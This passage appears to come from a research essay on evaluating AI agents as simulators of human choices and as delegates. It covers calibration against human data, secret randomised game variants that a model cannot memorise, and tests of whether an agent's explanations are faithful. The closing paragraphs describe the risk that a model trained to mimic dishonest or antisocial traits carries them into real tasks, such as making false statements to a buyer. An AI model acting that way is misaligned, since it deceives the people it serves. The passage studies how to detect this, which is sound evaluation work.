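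Published gains are also modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study found gains of up to 14%. Gains of this size may be worthwhile when human participants are expensive, but the predictions are far from replacing them.

Heuristic validation is enough for choosing which ideas to test on people, but not for drawing conclusions about people. Even the choice of ideas can go wrong. In a replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Calibration can support a conclusion, with a valid margin of error, about the population the human sample came from. It requires enough human data to estimate the model's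 errors, and its guarantees do not hold exactly for a single small sample.

The same caution applies to testing agents on new games. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which used scenarios new to the models. They also describe a solution by Manning and Horton, in which the evaluator first defines a complete set of games, for example by combining four group sizes, five endowments, five multipliers and three lengths into 300 versions. People then play a random sample of 60. The evaluator uses 30 of these to choose the best prompt and the other 30 to measure how well that prompt predicts people's play.

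Because the sample is random, the result applies to all 300 versions with a known margin of error, even if the model has memorized some of them. It does not apply to a new game with different rules. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping random variants secret so developers cannot train a model to recognize the test. They also suggest looking for play that stays the same when the payoffs change, which may mean the agent is following a memorized idea of fairness.

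### Objections

People disagree about what counts as a bias, so critics can object that a soundness score only measures the evaluator's preferences. A combined score does not avoid this dispute, because its weights also reflect a judgment about what matters. When soundness is scored separately, the evaluator at least states the standard and can apply several standards to the same choices. If the agent will serve owners with different standards, the evaluator should test whether its decisions change with their instructions.

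Honesty should not depend on the owner in this way, but the evaluator still has to define it. A seller who knows the brakes are worn and says nothing obeys a rule against false statements but breaks a duty to disclose known faults.

Checking an agent's reasons is also less reliable than it seems. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that influenced their answers. People's explanations are often inaccurate too, but researchers have had much longer to learn in what ways. The best check is to change the stated reason and see whether the choice changes. If an agent says it rejected $20 out of $100 because the division was unequal, it should accept $20 out of $40. If it rejects that too, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This test uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if the explanation was invented afterwards.

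Asking a model for forecasts and decisions separately roughly doubles the number of questions, which adds little expense, but collecting human choices in new games is expensive. An evaluator can check for consistency or false statements without human data, but measuring fidelity always requires it, and so does measuring best response against human players. An evaluator with a small budget could start with published human data and collect new data only for the decisions where an error would have serious consequences.

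The hardest problem may be keeping the two roles from affecting each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to express human biases and antisocial traits could produce manipulative or harmful content outside research, and recommend further safety training before any wider use. The effect can also go the other way, as when Agent B's own standard distorted its forecasts of other people.

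Using separate models for the two roles reduces the risk, but a company may want one model for both. The evaluator should then repeat the delegate's tests after any training that improves the simulator, and the simulator's tests after any training that makes the delegate more honest or rational. Leakage can also happen within a conversation. To test for this, the evaluator can have the agent play a dishonest seller in a simulation and then handle a real sale, and compare its false statements in the real sale with those it makes without a simulation first.
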